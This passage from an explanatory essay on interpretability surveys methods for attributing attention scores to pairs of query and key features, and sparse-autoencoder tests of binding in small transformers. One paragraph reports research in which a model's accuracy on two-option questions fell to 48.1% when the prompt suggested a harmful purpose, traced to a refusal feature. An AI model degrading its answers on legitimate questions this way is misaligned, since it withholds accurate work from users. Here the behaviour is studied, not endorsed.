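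They report many prompts for which this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless". One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features for "Sally" to the output "Sally", so it explains only that the model predicted a word that had occurred earlier. In another, a multiple-choice question, the graph leads back to the letter of the right option but doesn't show how the model chose it.

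A graph with frozen attention patterns would be just as uninformative about binding. If Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the graph for a question about Bob might have an edge from "Thailand" to "Bangkok". But it would not explain how the model selected Thailand over France, because that happens in the attention patterns, which the method treats as given.

### Multiplying out the score

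Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to fill this gap. Let x be the vector of the token that looks, and y the vector of the token it looks at. The head's matrices W_Q and W_K turn them into a query and a key, so

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀWy, where W = W_QᵀW_K

The score is bilinear: if we hold y fixed, it is linear in x, and if we hold x fixed, it is linear in y. So if x is the sum of two parts, the score is the sum of the scores that each part would get by itself. Kamath and colleagues use this property to replace each vector with its description from a sparse autoencoder:

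x = a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ + b + e

y = c₁v₁ + … + cₘvₘ + b + f

Here the v's are the autoencoder's directions, the a's and c's are the strengths at the two tokens, b is the autoencoder's constant, and e and f are the errors, the parts of each vector that it failed to rebuild. Multiplying out gives

score = a₁c₁(v₁ᵀWv₁) + a₁c₂(v₁ᵀWv₂) + … + terms with b + terms with e or f

The expansion has one term for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. A term's size depends on the strengths of both features and on the pair weight vᵢᵀWvⱼ, which comes from the head and the dictionary and so stays the same from prompt to prompt. Many models rescale the vectors before this step, and the method treats the rescaling as fixed for each prompt. Kamath and colleagues call this expansion QK attribution. They sort the terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones.

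This example uses the question about Bob, with invented numbers. At the last token, the features "needs a country" and "second pair" have strengths 1 and 2. "France" and "Thailand" both have the feature "country" with strength 1.5. "France" also has "first pair" and "Thailand" has "second pair", each with strength 1.

| Query feature | Key feature | Pair weight | Contribution at "France" | Contribution at "Thailand" |
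|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs a country | country | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| needs a country | first pair | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| needs a country | second pair | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
| second pair | country | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| second pair | first pair | −0.5 | −1.0 | – |
| second pair | second pair | 1.5 | – | 3.0 |
| Total | | | 3.6 | 7.6 |

If the constant and error terms are the same for both tokens, and the head can attend only to these two tokens, softmax gives "Thailand" 98% of the attention. The largest term, 4.5, explains why the head attends to countries but doesn't affect which of the two gets more attention. That depends on the two terms that involve the order of the pairs.

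The feature lists at the three tokens contain every feature in this table but none of the pair weights. Similarly, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, an earlier attempt at the problem, argues that finding features in the queries and keys separately would not show which keys matter to which queries.

The table can get very long. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders have about 100 active features per token, and a dictionary like that would give about 10,000 pairs for one head and two tokens. They had foreseen this drawback of the approach.

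A researcher also has to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph, which they call its head loading. For a source feature s at one token and a target feature t at another,

loading of head h = aₛ · aₜ · (vₜᵀOₕVₕvₛ) · (attention share from t's token to s's token)

Oₕ and Vₕ are the matrices the head uses for copying. In the original graphs, an edge could cross many layers, and the number of possible paths through the heads grew exponentially with the number of layers crossed. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. But effects through the other layers are then no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt.

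### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

Kamath and colleagues found two steps in how Haiku handles the "Aunt Sally" prompt. At "Sally", some heads attend to "Aunt" and write features that mean "the last token was Aunt". Their attention scores come mostly from "first name" features on the query side paired with "title before a name" features on the key side. Later, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" and copy the name. These heads seem to search both for any name and more specifically for names of aunts and uncles.

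To test the second step, they picked the heads with the highest loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They then reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those heads computed their scores, so the information the heads copied stayed the same. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They suspect that they had to intervene on so many heads because later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending to "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

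This is good evidence that the pair affects where the heads attend. But "name of an aunt or uncle" is a relational feature. It is active at "Sally" because of the word before it, so an earlier head had already bound the title to the name and stored the result in one token's list of features. The pair of features explains how the model uses that binding later.

The prompt also contains only one aunt. If it mentioned Aunt Sally and Uncle Joe, a feature that covers both aunts and uncles could not determine which name the model should repeat. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter when a text contains several names with titles, and leave that question for later work.

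In a second version of the prompt, the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends with "Aunt Mary". Haiku completes it with "Sue". The query-side feature "Mary" interacts with the key-side feature "token after 'Mary'". Independently, "name of an aunt or uncle" on the query side interacts with "name of an aunt or uncle" on the key side. The cross terms, such as query-side "Mary" with key-side "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak.

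The weak cross terms show that the head makes at least two separate comparisons, which means the table of contributions has rank at least 2. If the head made only one, every entry in the table would be a number for its row times a number for its column. The product of the two matching terms would then equal the product of the two cross terms, so both cross terms could not be small while both matching terms were large. Kamath and colleagues add that even this account is greatly simplified. For instance, the constant on the query side interacts with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query.

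### Choosing the correct answer

The multiple-choice question is about the year World War II ended, and its options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads responsible attend to tokens where "correct answer" features are active, which here are those of option B. The constant on the query side already pairs with these features, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

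To test this, they weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and, in some runs, added them to A or C. Haiku's answer changed as they varied the strength of these edits.

The "correct answer" feature also depends on a relation, because 1945 is correct only as an answer to this question. The graph suggests that the feature comes from two groups of features, one for 1945 as the end of the war and one for the question's wording. The rest of its origin is hidden in error nodes, which stand for what the dictionaries failed to capture. So the pair table clearly explains how the model selects an option it has already marked as correct, but explains much less completely how it marks the option.

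The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that this mechanism cannot be the full explanation. If the question comes after the options, a model that reads from left to right cannot determine which option is correct while it processes them. The author tested three Llama 3 models, each on a set of questions where it scored at least 90% whether the question came before or after the options. The heads that contributed most directly to the answer were nearly the same in both orders.

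The author concedes that the same heads could run on different features in the two cases, and later work at Anthropic makes this more plausible. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied one of these answer-selection heads on ordinary text. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head generally seems to pair a key feature of the kind "the model has marked this as relevant" with a query feature of the kind "about to produce content with that mark". The specific features differ between a quiz, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue. They also found that several of these key features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream but close together after the head's key matrix transforms them.

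Pairs of features can also push attention away. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Haiku answered a set of 129 two-option questions perfectly until the prompt suggested that the user had a harmful purpose. Accuracy then fell to 48.1%, although the "correct answer" feature still favoured the right option in 93% of cases. The usual pair still raised the right option's score, but a refusal feature on the query side interacted negatively with features for harmful phrases on the key side. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with "correct answer" itself, which the feature lists alone would not have shown.

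### Relations stored in the pair weights

The example of a banana's colour is closer to binding a property to an object. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attends from the colour back to "banana" if the two fit together, and another group does so if they don't. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

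Banana and yellow features together raise the scores of the first group and lower those of the second, while banana and red features do the reverse. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also check sums. In "18+5=23", a feature at "23" for numbers five apart interacts with "5".

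Luger and colleagues describe a head that picks out items that don't belong. They generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as in one country, although one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any other. In the residual stream, a country's vector is somewhat similar to those of its own cities (0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1). After the head's matrices transform them, the similarity becomes −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. The head therefore stores the relation "is in" as a negative similarity.

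These cases do answer the complaint that features leave out relations, since neither "banana" nor "yellow" contains the fact that they go together. But the model learned that fact in training. Whether the duck is on the capybara changes from text to text, so a fixed weight between "duck" and "capybara" cannot represent it. To represent it, the head has to compare features that the text determines, such as the order features in the invented example.

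### Finding the directions without a dictionary

Lee and colleagues developed a method that looks for such comparisons without a dictionary of features. The order and lexical signals for objects in boxes, described in the previous section, come from this method.

The method needs many examples of a query together with two keys. One key matches the query in the property of interest, and the other does not. Everything else about the two keys is the same on average. For each query q and key k, the researchers calculate the outer product, which is a table of numbers. They average these tables separately for the matching and the mismatched keys, and subtract:

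ΔC = average of qkᵀ (matching) − average of qkᵀ (mismatched)

Suppose a query and a key each have two numbers, both of which are 1 or −1. The first represents order and the second represents the object's name. The product of the first numbers is 1 when the orders match and −1 when they don't. The names vary at random in both groups, so every product involving a name averages 0. The difference between the two groups' average products is therefore 2 for the pair of order numbers and 0 for the other three pairs.

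In a real head, the signal does not line up with single numbers in the query and key vectors, so Lee and colleagues apply singular value decomposition to ΔC. This writes the matrix as a sum of pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, in order of importance. They keep the fewest pairs that account for 99% of the squared size of ΔC. The number of pairs they keep is the dimension of the signal.

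The researchers first tested the method on small attention heads trained on artificial data. Each head received 16 vectors and a selector, and had to retrieve a label from the vector that matched the selector in two hidden variables. As long as the head had more dimensions than the two variables together, the method recovered the correct dimension of each. When the researchers swapped the parts of two keys that encoded both variables, all the attention moved from one vector to the other. Swapping random parts of the same size had much less effect.

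When the head had too few dimensions, it stored the two variables in overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the right numbers. Even with enough dimensions, heads often split a variable into independent components. Lee and colleagues conclude that the property a researcher chooses to contrast need not be the unit the model uses.

The first heads examined in Llama 3.1-8B pick out members of a category, such as the fruits in a mixed list. The signal for each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping two tokens' coordinates in these five dimensions moved much, but not all, of the attention from an item in the right category to an item in another.

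For binding, they studied nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. They built the contrast for the order signal with one fixed object as the query, then tested it on objects not used in the contrast. A signal that worked only for the original object would have failed this test.

The method can also divide up a head's score. Lee and colleagues split the query vector into a part in the order directions, a part in the lexical directions, and the rest. Because the score is linear in the query, the scores of these three parts add up to the total score for every token. They remove the order part first, so it includes any overlap between the order and lexical directions.

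In their example of this breakdown, the head relies more on the lexical signal than on order, and part of the score remains unexplained. The order part also gives some weight to one wrong box, and the lexical part gives some to another. These errors may not be visible in the final attention pattern.

### Other ways to divide up attention

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes multi-token transcoders, which replace an attention layer with simpler learned parts. Their latents can read from one token and write to another, and each uses its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Many of the 100,000 latents in a transcoder for an 18-layer model had clear patterns, such as attending to surprising items in a list. When the researchers limited each latent to one head, the transcoder typically needed two to four times as many active latents to reach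 the same error. They take this as evidence that models spread some attention features over several heads.

Because multi-token transcoders reuse the original heads' attention patterns, they cannot explain why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn the patterns too, using pairs of one query direction and one key direction whose products add up to the attention score. The pairs reproduced the original patterns poorly when a reasonable number were active. About a thousand pairs accounted for nearly all of the performance, and these were for induction, the kind of repetition in the "Aunt Sally" prompt.

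*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) provides similar evidence. It replaces an attention layer with many small heads that each write in only one direction. Performance dropped when the researchers reduced the number of dimensions in which queries and keys could interact. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has combined these small heads with transcoders, so that attention gets its own nodes in the graph. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a tool for viewing such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, shows each attention node with the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its score.

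Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, apply singular value decomposition to the head's matrix W, without a dictionary or replacement layers. Each resulting direction is a channel through which earlier parts of the model can influence the head. Their method, ACC++, ranks pairs of one earlier part and one channel by their effect on the attention share, then removes them in that order until the share falls below a threshold.

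They tested it on several tasks, including one in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For this task in Gemma-2 2B, the circuit had 87 nodes and 215 connections on average, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the earlier version of the method. A language model then wrote a short description of each signal. In a statistical test, the descriptions fitted better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The low share in the largest model suggests that many of the directions a head uses have no simple description.

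Researchers can also change the model to make it easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training GPT-2 so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Accounting for 90% of the effect on the output took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse version than in the original. The resulting explanation is shorter, but it describes the retrained model rather than the original.

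### What the pairs leave out

Softmax converts query-key scores into attention shares that sum to one, so a token can gain attention because another token's score falls. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every token, including the negative ones, but have to look for the important competing tokens by hand. Luger and colleagues note that a head could follow a rule such as "look at A if it is present, otherwise at B" by giving A a higher score. Studying one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal this rule. ACC++ does better because it measures the effect on attention shares after softmax.

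Position is also a problem. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position. The attention score then depends on information that is not in the residual stream, so no list of residual stream features can include it. The decomposition can still be exact if the calculation accounts for the rotation, as Franco and colleagues do by rotating the token vectors first. But a reader then needs to consider the rotation as well as the features to understand why a head prefers a nearby match to a distant one.

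The method also includes error terms in the total, which keeps the arithmetic correct, but these terms have no labels. In the experiment with harmful purposes, they interacted with the refusal feature in ways that Anthropic's researchers had not fully worked out.

Even terms with clear labels may not reveal a general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head that does several unrelated jobs, one of which is to attend from the end of a year to its beginning. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the relevant pair of features appears to be "current token is 1" and "current token is 776". These labels suggest that the head does the same for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers varied the year, however, the head attended back strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that the attributions had not indicated.

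### A table in place of a list

Query-key attribution keeps the features but explains each head with a table instead of a list. The rows are query features, the columns are key features, and the entries come from the model's weights. The rule that "second pair" on one token goes with "second pair" on another is now an explicit entry in this table.

With 16,000 features, the full table for one head has 256 million pairs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates the table from the weights alone and looks for features that get unusually concentrated attention as queries or keys. The entries are not independent, because they all come from the same matrix W, whose rank is limited by the size of the head's queries and keys. A large table may therefore reduce to a few comparisons, like the two or three dimensions for order that Lee and colleagues found.

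Some entries in the table cover new combinations better than others. A weight between "banana" and "yellow" is useful only for bananas, so the model needs another for lemons. But a weight that matches "second pair" with "second pair" works for any two things, even a duck and a capybara that the model has never seen together, provided that earlier layers have put the right order feature on each token.

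## Tests in small transformers whose binding mechanism is known

An autoencoder trained on a large language model is hard to grade because nobody knows which features the model really uses. In a small enough network, researchers can first work out how it binds and then check whether an autoencoder finds the same parts. Wattenberg and Viégas called for such experiments in 2024. They worried, among other things, about what they call dark matter, information that a network uses but that methods for finding features systematically miss. Three short studies from 2025 and 2026 have since looked into this. Their transformers have attention heads but no feed-forward layers, which normally process each token's vector separately.

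### Looking up a fact

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes a two-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one of the contributors, gives most of the details. Each prompt lists five to eight synthetic facts and ends with a question. In words, a prompt might be "Alice lives-in Paris, Bob works-in London, lives-in Alice?", with the answer "Paris". The researchers put the relation before the entity in the question, reversing the order in the facts, so that the network couldn't succeed just by continuing a repeated sequence. After 16 million training examples, the network answered every test question correctly.

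The researchers then trained linear probes on the vectors at the commas. Before the first layer, a probe identified a fact's answer 1.13% of the time, about chance for 100 possible answers. After that layer, it was right every time. One of the layer's two heads copied the answer to the comma. The other copied the entity and the relation, and a probe on its output identified this pair every time but never the answer. The write-up calls the entity-relation pair the address and the answer the payload.

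### An address made by addition

The network could have learned an unrelated vector for each address, or it could have built addresses from parts. To find out, the researchers averaged the address head's output for each of the 1,000 pairs of entity e and relation r, and compared the averages with a sum:

address(e, r) ≈ μ + u(e) + v(r)

Here μ is the same for all pairs, u depends only on the entity, and v depends only on the relation. This formula explained 99.8% of the variance between pairs. The similarity between the predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.9996 and was never below 0.9921, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

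The fit is much too good to come from the formula's flexibility alone. If there are 100 entities, the same as the number of answers, then the 1,000 pairs cover ten relations. In that case, the best-fitting formula of this kind would explain only about 11% of the variance in 1,000 unrelated random vectors.

But the network's design makes an additive address likely. A first-layer head copies from vectors that contain little more than single tokens, so it can produce a non-additive address only if the shares of attention it gives the entity and the relation change from pair to pair. So the result shows that this network worked without special vectors for combinations, but it doesn't show that a network with feed-forward layers, which can compute such combinations, would also work without them.

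The complete comma vector is a case of additive matrix binding, because the two heads have their own matrices. If the same entities can occur in both places, the network would have two echo features for Paris, one direction for when a question is about Paris and another for when Paris is the answer.

### Finding the matching comma

At the question mark, the address head collects the entity and relation from the question. The second layer's two heads turn the resulting vector into queries and compare them with the keys at the commas. Both heads scored the correct comma highest in every test prompt, with average margins of 103.2 and 102.5 over the best wrong comma. Even a tenth of that margin would give the correct comma nearly all the attention.

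The network doesn't need a vector that means "Alice and lives-in" as a unit, because query-key scores add up feature by feature, so the entity and the relation at a comma contribute separately. To use invented numbers, suppose a matching entity and a matching relation each add 50. For the question of where Alice lives, the comma for the fact that Alice lives in Paris scores 100, while a comma for a fact about where Alice works or where Bob lives scores 50.

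The researchers also compared one head's queries with the other head's keys. These mixed pairs found the correct comma at rates near chance, so each head has its own code for addresses.

To test whether the network uses the addresses, the researchers patched them. In the example, they would write the address "Alice, lives-in" onto Bob's comma and leave the payload "London" there. Two commas then match the question, and the network splits its prediction between Paris and London. When they also corrupted the address at Alice's own comma, the network switched to the wrong fact's answer. The gap between the two answers' scores went from 24.46 in favour of the original answer to 24.49 in favour of the other one, and either gap amounts to odds of more than ten billion to one.

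This is strong evidence that addresses determine which fact the network retrieves. But the patch moves the whole address, so it doesn't show whether replacing only the entity part would make the network retrieve the new entity's answer for the same relation. The additive formula predicts that it would.

### What the autoencoders recovered

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the address head's output and on the residual stream after the first layer, which also contains the payload. Each autoencoder had 1,024 latents, with about eight active per token. They explained about 99.9% and 99.7% of the variance, respectively. According to *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, the network still performed the task perfectly when it ran on reconstructed activations.

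To check whether single latents matched the known parts, the researchers used the F1 score. It combines precision P, the share of a latent's activations that fall on the right class, with recall R, the share of the class on which the latent is active:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For each entity, relation, payload and address, they chose the latent with the highest F1 and averaged these scores. The table's last column shows what a perfect dictionary would score with one latent for each entity, relation and payload, but none for whole addresses. It assumes 100 entities and ten relations that occur equally often.

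| Variable | Where | Average best F1 | Perfect dictionary of separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Address head's output | 0.585 | 1.00 |
| Relation | Address head's output | 0.778 | 1.00 |
| Payload | Residual stream | 0.958 | 1.00 |
| Whole address | Residual stream | 0.195 | 0.18 |

A linear probe at the same place in the residual stream identified the whole address with 100% accuracy. The write-up presents the contrast with 0.195 as a small example of the dark matter problem. The network represents and uses the address, but no latent represents it.

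The last column suggests a milder reading of this contrast. If the network builds an address by adding an entity part and a relation part, a good dictionary should have latents for the parts. A perfect "Alice" latent is active on all ten addresses that involve Alice, so as a detector for "Alice, lives-in" it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. Its F1 is 2/11, or 0.18, almost exactly the autoencoder's score. A dictionary that had learned the parts correctly would therefore score low on whole addresses, but a reader could still identify the address from two active latents.

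The probe's perfect accuracy does not show that the network has a feature for each address either. A probe with 1,000 possible answers scores each one and picks the highest. It can give "Alice, lives-in" one point for Alice and one for lives-in, so the correct address gets two points and every other address gets at most one. The probe can therefore find combinations in a network that stores only their parts, which is the reverse of Olah's colour example, where a probe finds "red" in a network that stores only combinations.

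The scores for entities and relations are harder to defend. A latent with an F1 of 0.585 that was active whenever its entity occurred would be right only about 41% of the times it was active, so "Alice" would be a misleading label for it. The same calculation for a relation with an F1 of 0.778 gives about 64%. Both scores are still far above those of a latent that is always active, which would get 0.02 for an entity and 0.18 for a relation.

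The average F1 alone can't show what went wrong, because different failures can give similar scores. A latent shared by two entities would score 0.67, and one shared by three would score 0.50. A latent active for only one entity, and with only four of its ten relations, would score 0.57. Several latents that overlap in the right way could still identify the entity together, as O'Reilly and Busby's coarse-coded units do. F1 also treats each latent as either on or off, so it can miss information in how strongly a latent is active.

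### Room in the dictionary

The size of the dictionary cannot explain these results. It had 1,024 latents, enough for one per address at the address head's output, where there were 1,000 addresses. In the residual stream, one latent for each address and each of the 100 payloads would require 1,100. But if every payload had its own latent, the remaining 924 would still cover 92% of the addresses, and the average F1 for addresses could have been above 0.9. Representing the parts separately would require only 210 latents (100 for entities, 10 for relations and 100 for payloads), and the autoencoder had almost five times that many.

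Nor does superposition seem to be the obstacle. The residual stream has 256 dimensions, so 210 directions could all be perpendicular.

A more likely cause is that training did little to favor the right parts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* explains that if there are more possible features than dimensions, many different dictionaries can produce the same activations, and something else has to select one. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that few features are active at a time. An address has only two parts besides the constant, but the autoencoder could use eight latents. One latent for the whole address, two for its parts, or several overlapping ones would all stay within that limit and could all rebuild the vector perfectly. The payload is easier in this respect because it does not divide into parts.

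In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested how the number of active latents affects what an autoencoder learns. They made artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features, with 11 active on average. An autoencoder that used 11 latents at a time learned all the features exactly. With 18, some latents became mixtures of features, although many were still correct, and with 5, every latent was affected.

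Their results also show why good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents are right. At 5 active latents, the autoencoder with the wrong latents had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while one they built from the true features had an error of 4.88. The wrong latents combined features that tend to occur together, so a few of them could describe more of each vector.

In the address experiment, eight active latents for two or three real parts would be too many, which is less harmful than too few. The excess could account for some of the blurring, but how much is uncertain because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial features were not arranged as entities and relations. They propose choosing the number of active latents by measuring how similar the dictionary's directions are to one another, since in their artificial data the similarity was lowest at the correct number. Rerunning the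 address experiment with two or three active latents would show whether the entity and relation scores rise.

### One fact for each token

Every fact in the prompts ended with a comma, so the network never had to represent two facts in one vector. The vector at each comma holds one address and one payload, so a good feature list there would be "Alice, lives-in, Paris". Their shared position binds the address to the payload, as in the feature lists for separate image patches. Adding the facts about Alice and Bob into one vector would have brought back the ambiguity of sentences with two clauses.

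This is a fair model of cases in which each token's vector describes one thing, but it is weak evidence about networks that must represent a whole scene in a single vector. *How can embedding models binding concepts* (2026), a set of slides, describes experiments on such networks. The researchers trained pairs of encoders from scratch in the style of CLIP, a model that learns to give matching images and texts similar vectors. The training data were artificial, with several objects per example, and the test objects were unseen combinations of concepts. The encoders learned early to recognise single concepts in new combinations, and with enough combinations in the training data they also became accurate on whole objects.

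The researchers then used probes to study the structure behind this success. A probe that only added up contributions from single concepts could recognise the concepts but not the objects. Probes with product terms, such as yellow × square, recognised objects better, even in unseen combinations. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that quadratic probes recover binding from the summary vectors of vision transformers. So small networks can learn to bind several objects in one vector, but the additive formula that describes the commas well does not describe those vectors.

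An ordinary sparse autoencoder can only add up its latents' directions, so it can represent products only by giving each combination its own latent. *PolySAE* (2026) proposes a decoder that also includes interactions between latents. Its introduction gives the example of "Starbucks", which means something other than "star" plus "coffee". Such a decoder might help with embedding models, but it would improve very little on the simple sum for the address vectors, where that sum already explains 99.8% of the variance.

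### Order in the strengths

Addition works for an address because an entity and a relation are different kinds of thing, so "Alice, lives-in" can't be confused with "lives-in, Alice". A pair of similar things, such as two animals, needs something to mark their order. Additive matrix binding does this by giving each position its own directions. *Order by Scale*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reports a network that used a different method.

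The network was again a small transformer with only attention heads. Its task was to copy an ordered pair of tokens, which required it to compress the pair into one vector. The researchers found that it kept one direction for each token and encoded the order in their relative strengths:

r = αx + βy

Here x is the vector for the first token and y is the vector for the second. Exchanging the tokens gives αy + βx, which differs from r by (α − β)(x − y). If the two weights are equal, the difference is zero and the order is lost. If they differ, the order survives. For example, let the first animal have a strength of 0.7 and the second 0.3:

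| Input | Which features are active | Features with strengths |
|---|---|---|
| duck, capybara | duck, capybara | duck 0.7, capybara 0.3 |
| capybara, duck | duck, capybara | duck 0.3, capybara 0.7 |

Only the list with strengths differs between the two inputs, and anyone who knows that the animal with the greater strength came first can read the order from it. Wattenberg and Viégas's definition allows both kinds of list, since they describe a feature's coefficient as its weight "or sometimes just presence or absence". *Order by Scale* presents its result as a challenge to the common view that features are binary and independent.

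An attention head produces a weighted sum of this kind whenever it gives two tokens unequal attention weights. A single head applies the same matrix to both tokens, so using a separate matrix for each place would take at least two heads. Relative strength therefore requires fewer heads, which suits a small network.

Representing order by feature strength is also fragile. In the copying task, a token is either present or absent, so its strength can be used to represent order. In ordinary text or images, strength may also reflect how clearly something is present. Suppose a faint capybara, at 0.4 of full strength, comes before a clear duck, and the order weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The capybara's strength is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the duck's is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so someone comparing them would wrongly conclude that the duck came first. Interference causes a similar problem when the strengths are close.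 If the capybara has strength 0.48 and the duck 0.52, a third feature of strength 1 whose direction overlaps with the capybara's by 0.05 would raise the capybara's reading to 0.53 and reverse the apparent order. These errors become more likely in longer sequences, because more strengths have to fit into the same range.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) had already described a related mechanism in recurrent networks that had to memorise and repeat a sequence. The networks represented the token at each position by the size of its vector rather than its direction. The researchers call this an onion representation because each position is a layer at its own scale. A method that looks for a separate direction for each position would find none.

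### A latent whose value matters

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, a 2026 follow-up to *Order by Scale*, tests whether sparse autoencoders can recover order from the copying network. The researchers found latents whose values, not just whether they were active, varied with the order of the pair. In one autoencoder, the strength of one latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the network attended to the first token than to the second. That latent accounts for about 65% of the variation in the difference. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was between −0.004 and 0.004.

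The researchers then multiplied this latent's strength by a factor, which swapped the order of 49.8% of all outputs and 77.8% of those for which the latent was active. Multiplying a strength of zero has no effect, so these figures imply that the latent was active for about 64% of outputs. For the other 36%, the information about order must be elsewhere in the dictionary or in the part of the vector that the autoencoder missed.

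This is the kind of intervention needed for the duck and capybara example, since it changes the order and leaves the tokens alone. It also shows especially clearly why the latents' strengths should be kept. Scaling an active latent by a positive factor leaves it active, so a list of which latents are active would be the same before and after a change that can reverse what the network does.

Researchers often ignore how strongly latents activate, and only count which ones are active or score them as yes-or-no detectors, as in the F1 scores for the address network. This would hide most of what this latent encodes. The graded latent also has an advantage over role-specific features because it works for every pair of tokens, so the dictionary does not need a "first" and a "second" version of each token.

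But the earlier study had shown that order depended on the relative strengths, so the researchers knew which quantity to compare the latents with. Someone who found this latent in an unfamiliar model would see it active on about two thirds of the inputs, with all kinds of tokens, and could easily dismiss it as meaningless.

### From small models to large ones

Experiments on small models can show that a mechanism is possible and that a tool can miss it. In the address network, an autoencoder achieves good reconstruction without finding the network's own variables. The copying network is a counterexample to the idea that only a feature's presence matters. Both results hold regardless of what larger models do.

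Large models may not use the same mechanisms, because the solution can change with the size of the network. In the study of recurrent networks, those with 48 or 64 hidden units learned only onion representations. Those with 128, 512 or 1,024 units stored the tokens in separate sets of directions for each position, as role-specific features would, although the researchers found these compatible with onion mechanisms too. The solution can also depend on the training data, since Li and Webb's networks relied less on identifiers when the vocabulary was very small. *Order by Scale* leaves two steps for future work, removing the constraints of its toy setting and looking for the mechanism in language models.

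There is evidence for addresses from language models themselves. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) numbered the entities and relations in texts of several sentences. In two families of models, they could read both numbers linearly from the vector at the attribute, the word that an entity and a relation together pick out. The vectors formed something like a grid, with one cell for each combination of entity and relation, and a different context shifted the grid by a fixed vector. Changing the activations within the small set of dimensions containing the grid systematically changed the models' answers about relations.

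An additive address also produces a grid, because moving from one entity to another shifts the vector by the same amount whatever the relation is. The large models therefore seem to share some of the toy network's structure, but with different coordinates. In the toy network, the comma's vector contains the entity's identity, such as "Alice". Dai and colleagues' grid is based on numbers, such as "second entity", which are closer to Feng and Steinhardt's identifiers. Dai and colleagues found the grid by regression on numbers that they had assigned, so their result, like the probe results on the toy network, doesn't show that an autoencoder would have found the structure.

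## The argument that circuits carry the relations

The most general reply to the binding critique is that a feature list does leave out who does what to whom, but that this is not a failure. On this view, features are only the parts of an explanation, and the relations are in the circuits, the computations that connect the features.

### The reply in premises

1. A feature represents a property at a token, such as "duck" at the second word.
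2. What a network does with that property depends on which feature at which token affects which other feature.
3. A full explanation therefore includes these effects as well as the features.
4. The difference between "the duck is on the capybara" and its reverse lies in these effects, so a bare list was never meant to show it.

The first three premises describe a long-standing research programme. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) traces the pairing of features with circuits to a 2020 proposal by Chris Olah and colleagues. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) recalls that Anthropic's team aimed to decompose networks into components and describe "how these components interact to support behavior". Kamath and colleagues define an edge in their graphs as "the influence of a source feature on a target feature". The fourth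 premise makes this programme a reply to the binding critique. None of the statements above was a response to it, and Kamath and colleagues list entity binding among the topics they still want to study.

Grindrod's example of a circuit comes from the prompt "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". The model activates features for capitals and states, then one for Texas, which makes "Austin" more likely. A graph shows that "Texas" contributed to "Austin", which a list of these features would not show.

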